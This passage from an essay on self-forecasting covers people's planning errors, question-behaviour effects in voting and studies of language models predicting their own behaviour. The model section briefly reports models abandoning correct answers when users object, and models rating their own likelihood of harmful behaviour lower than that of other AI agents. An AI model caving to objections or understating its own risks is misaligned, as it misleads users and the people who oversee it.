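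The same study tested whether reminding people of their record improves their forecasts. A control group only made a forecast, while a second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described how that might happen.

| Group | Average delay beyond the forecast | Finished on time | Average size of error |
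|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.3 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 1.0 day | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Linked the past to this task | 0.1 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made little difference. Linking the past to the task removed the bias, because forecasts that were too late now balanced those that were too early, but the typical error was as large as before. Removing the bias would help someone who has promised a client a date and will pay a penalty for missing it, but not someone who has to book a printer for the exact day.

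The students were free to depart from their records, and did, so this is not a full test of reference-class forecasting. On average they still forecast finishing about four days before the deadline. *Unskilled and optimistic* reports a similar result for competitive bridge players. The players knew how good they were compared with others, remembered their results without bias and received feedback after every session. They kept predicting better results than they got, so an agent can have an accurate record of itself and still not use it.

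### Does asking for a forecast change the behaviour?

In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman published experiments in which people's forecasts of their own behaviour partly came true because he had asked for them. He called the errors in such forecasts self-erasing. In one experiment, about 48 per cent of the people he asked for a forecast predicted that they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for charity. When someone later made the request, 31 per cent of this group agreed, compared with 4 per cent of people who had made no prediction.

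The size of the error therefore depends on the comparison. The forecast of 48 per cent was 17 points too high for the people who made it, but 44 points too high for people who had not been asked for one. The 17-point error measures how well people predict what they will do once they have made a forecast. To measure how well they predict what they would have done otherwise, researchers need a second group who make no forecast. If asking students about daffodils made some of them buy one, the gap of 40 points understates the error in their forecasts of their ordinary behaviour.

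Later experiments on voting suggest that the effect is usually much smaller. In the 1980s, researchers telephoned a few dozen students at Ohio State University a day or two before an election and asked whether they expected to vote. Turnout among these students was about 25 percentage points higher than in a comparison group, although a similar question about registering to vote had no statistically significant effect. In 2008, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers ran an experiment with about 287,000 registered voters in Pennsylvania. Asking people only whether they intended to vote had no detectable effect. Adding questions about when they would go, where they would be coming from and how they would get there raised turnout by about 4 points among those the callers reached.

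In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests covering many kinds of behaviour and found a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50 to 60 per cent. The true average may be lower, since journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. An effect in this direction can't explain the gap in Dunning's voting study, because it would bring behaviour closer to the forecasts.

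### Forecasts by language models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers can train a second model on a record of the first one's behaviour, then compare how well the two models forecast what the first will do. They can't do this with people, because they can't give one person a complete record of another's behaviour under controlled conditions.

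In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared models' forecasts of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour, using models that are now several generations old. For example, they asked a model whether its response to a given prompt would be an even number, then ran the prompt separately to check. Before fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), the forecasts were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on new sets of prompts.

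Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to forecast the behaviour of another model, Llama 70B, using as many examples of Llama's behaviour as Llama itself had been given. Llama's forecasts of its own behaviour were still 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. They inferred that Llama had access to information about itself that wasn't in the examples. The method failed on more complex tasks, such as forecasting features of a story the model would write.

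Song and colleagues have disputed this inference. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and that every model resembles itself most. After accounting for this similarity, they found no further advantage for self-prediction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged self-access as mixed.

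In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' forecasts of how often they would behave in a given way, rather than forecasts of single answers. They used nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One test measured, for each of many academic subjects, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and measured rates.

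| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The record made the forecasts more accurate, and an outside model used it better than the model the record described. Replacing "you" in the questions with "capable AI agents in general" made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The best forecast was a base rate, the average behaviour of other models. Much like people, models were also biased in their own favour. Their forecasts of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.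 Larger, newer models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge, although the data can't rule out a small one.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow forecasts, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the forecasts partly described the models as they were before training. This is the fixed-point problem of public forecasts, except that training changes the behaviour instead of an announcement. In an earlier, more encouraging result, Binder and colleagues deliberately changed a model's behaviour and found that its forecasts changed with it.

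The two studies' results may differ because one concerned forecasts of single answers and the other concerned forecasts of rates. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can forecast its answer to a particular prompt by partly running the same computation, whereas no single computation contains how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. This is plausible, but they offer it only as an interpretation.

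### Habits, frequencies and new choices

People with a good record of their past behaviour can forecast how often they will do something more accurately than whether they will do it on a particular occasion. Suppose a woman gets up at six to run on 70 per cent of the mornings when she has decided to. If her habits stay the same and the mornings are independent, she can expect to get up on about 70 of the next 100 such mornings, with about a 95 per cent chance that the number will be between 61 and 79. Her best forecast for tomorrow is that she will get up, and it has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. A longer record wouldn't reduce that chance, but it might fall if she found something that distinguishes the mornings when she gets up from the others, such as how late she went to bed.

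Single acts are predictable when they follow a habit with few exceptions, like Lloyd's order at the restaurant in Santa Fe. But past behaviour is a good guide only while circumstances remain similar, and the students with the computer assignment show that an agent may not notice when circumstances have changed.

An agent facing a new kind of choice has no record of its own to consult. Dunning recommends asking what other people do in the same situation, or leaving the forecast to someone who knows the agent a little. This is good advice for the public, socially approved acts he studied, where intentions are the least reliable guide to behaviour, but it doesn't apply to everything about a person. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire argues that people judge their own anxiety and optimism better than their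 friends can, but that friends are better judges of visible behaviour, such as assertiveness. For example, a woman invited to give her first speech is probably the best judge of how nervous she feels, but a friend who has watched her avoid speaking up in meetings for years may have a better idea of whether she will accept.
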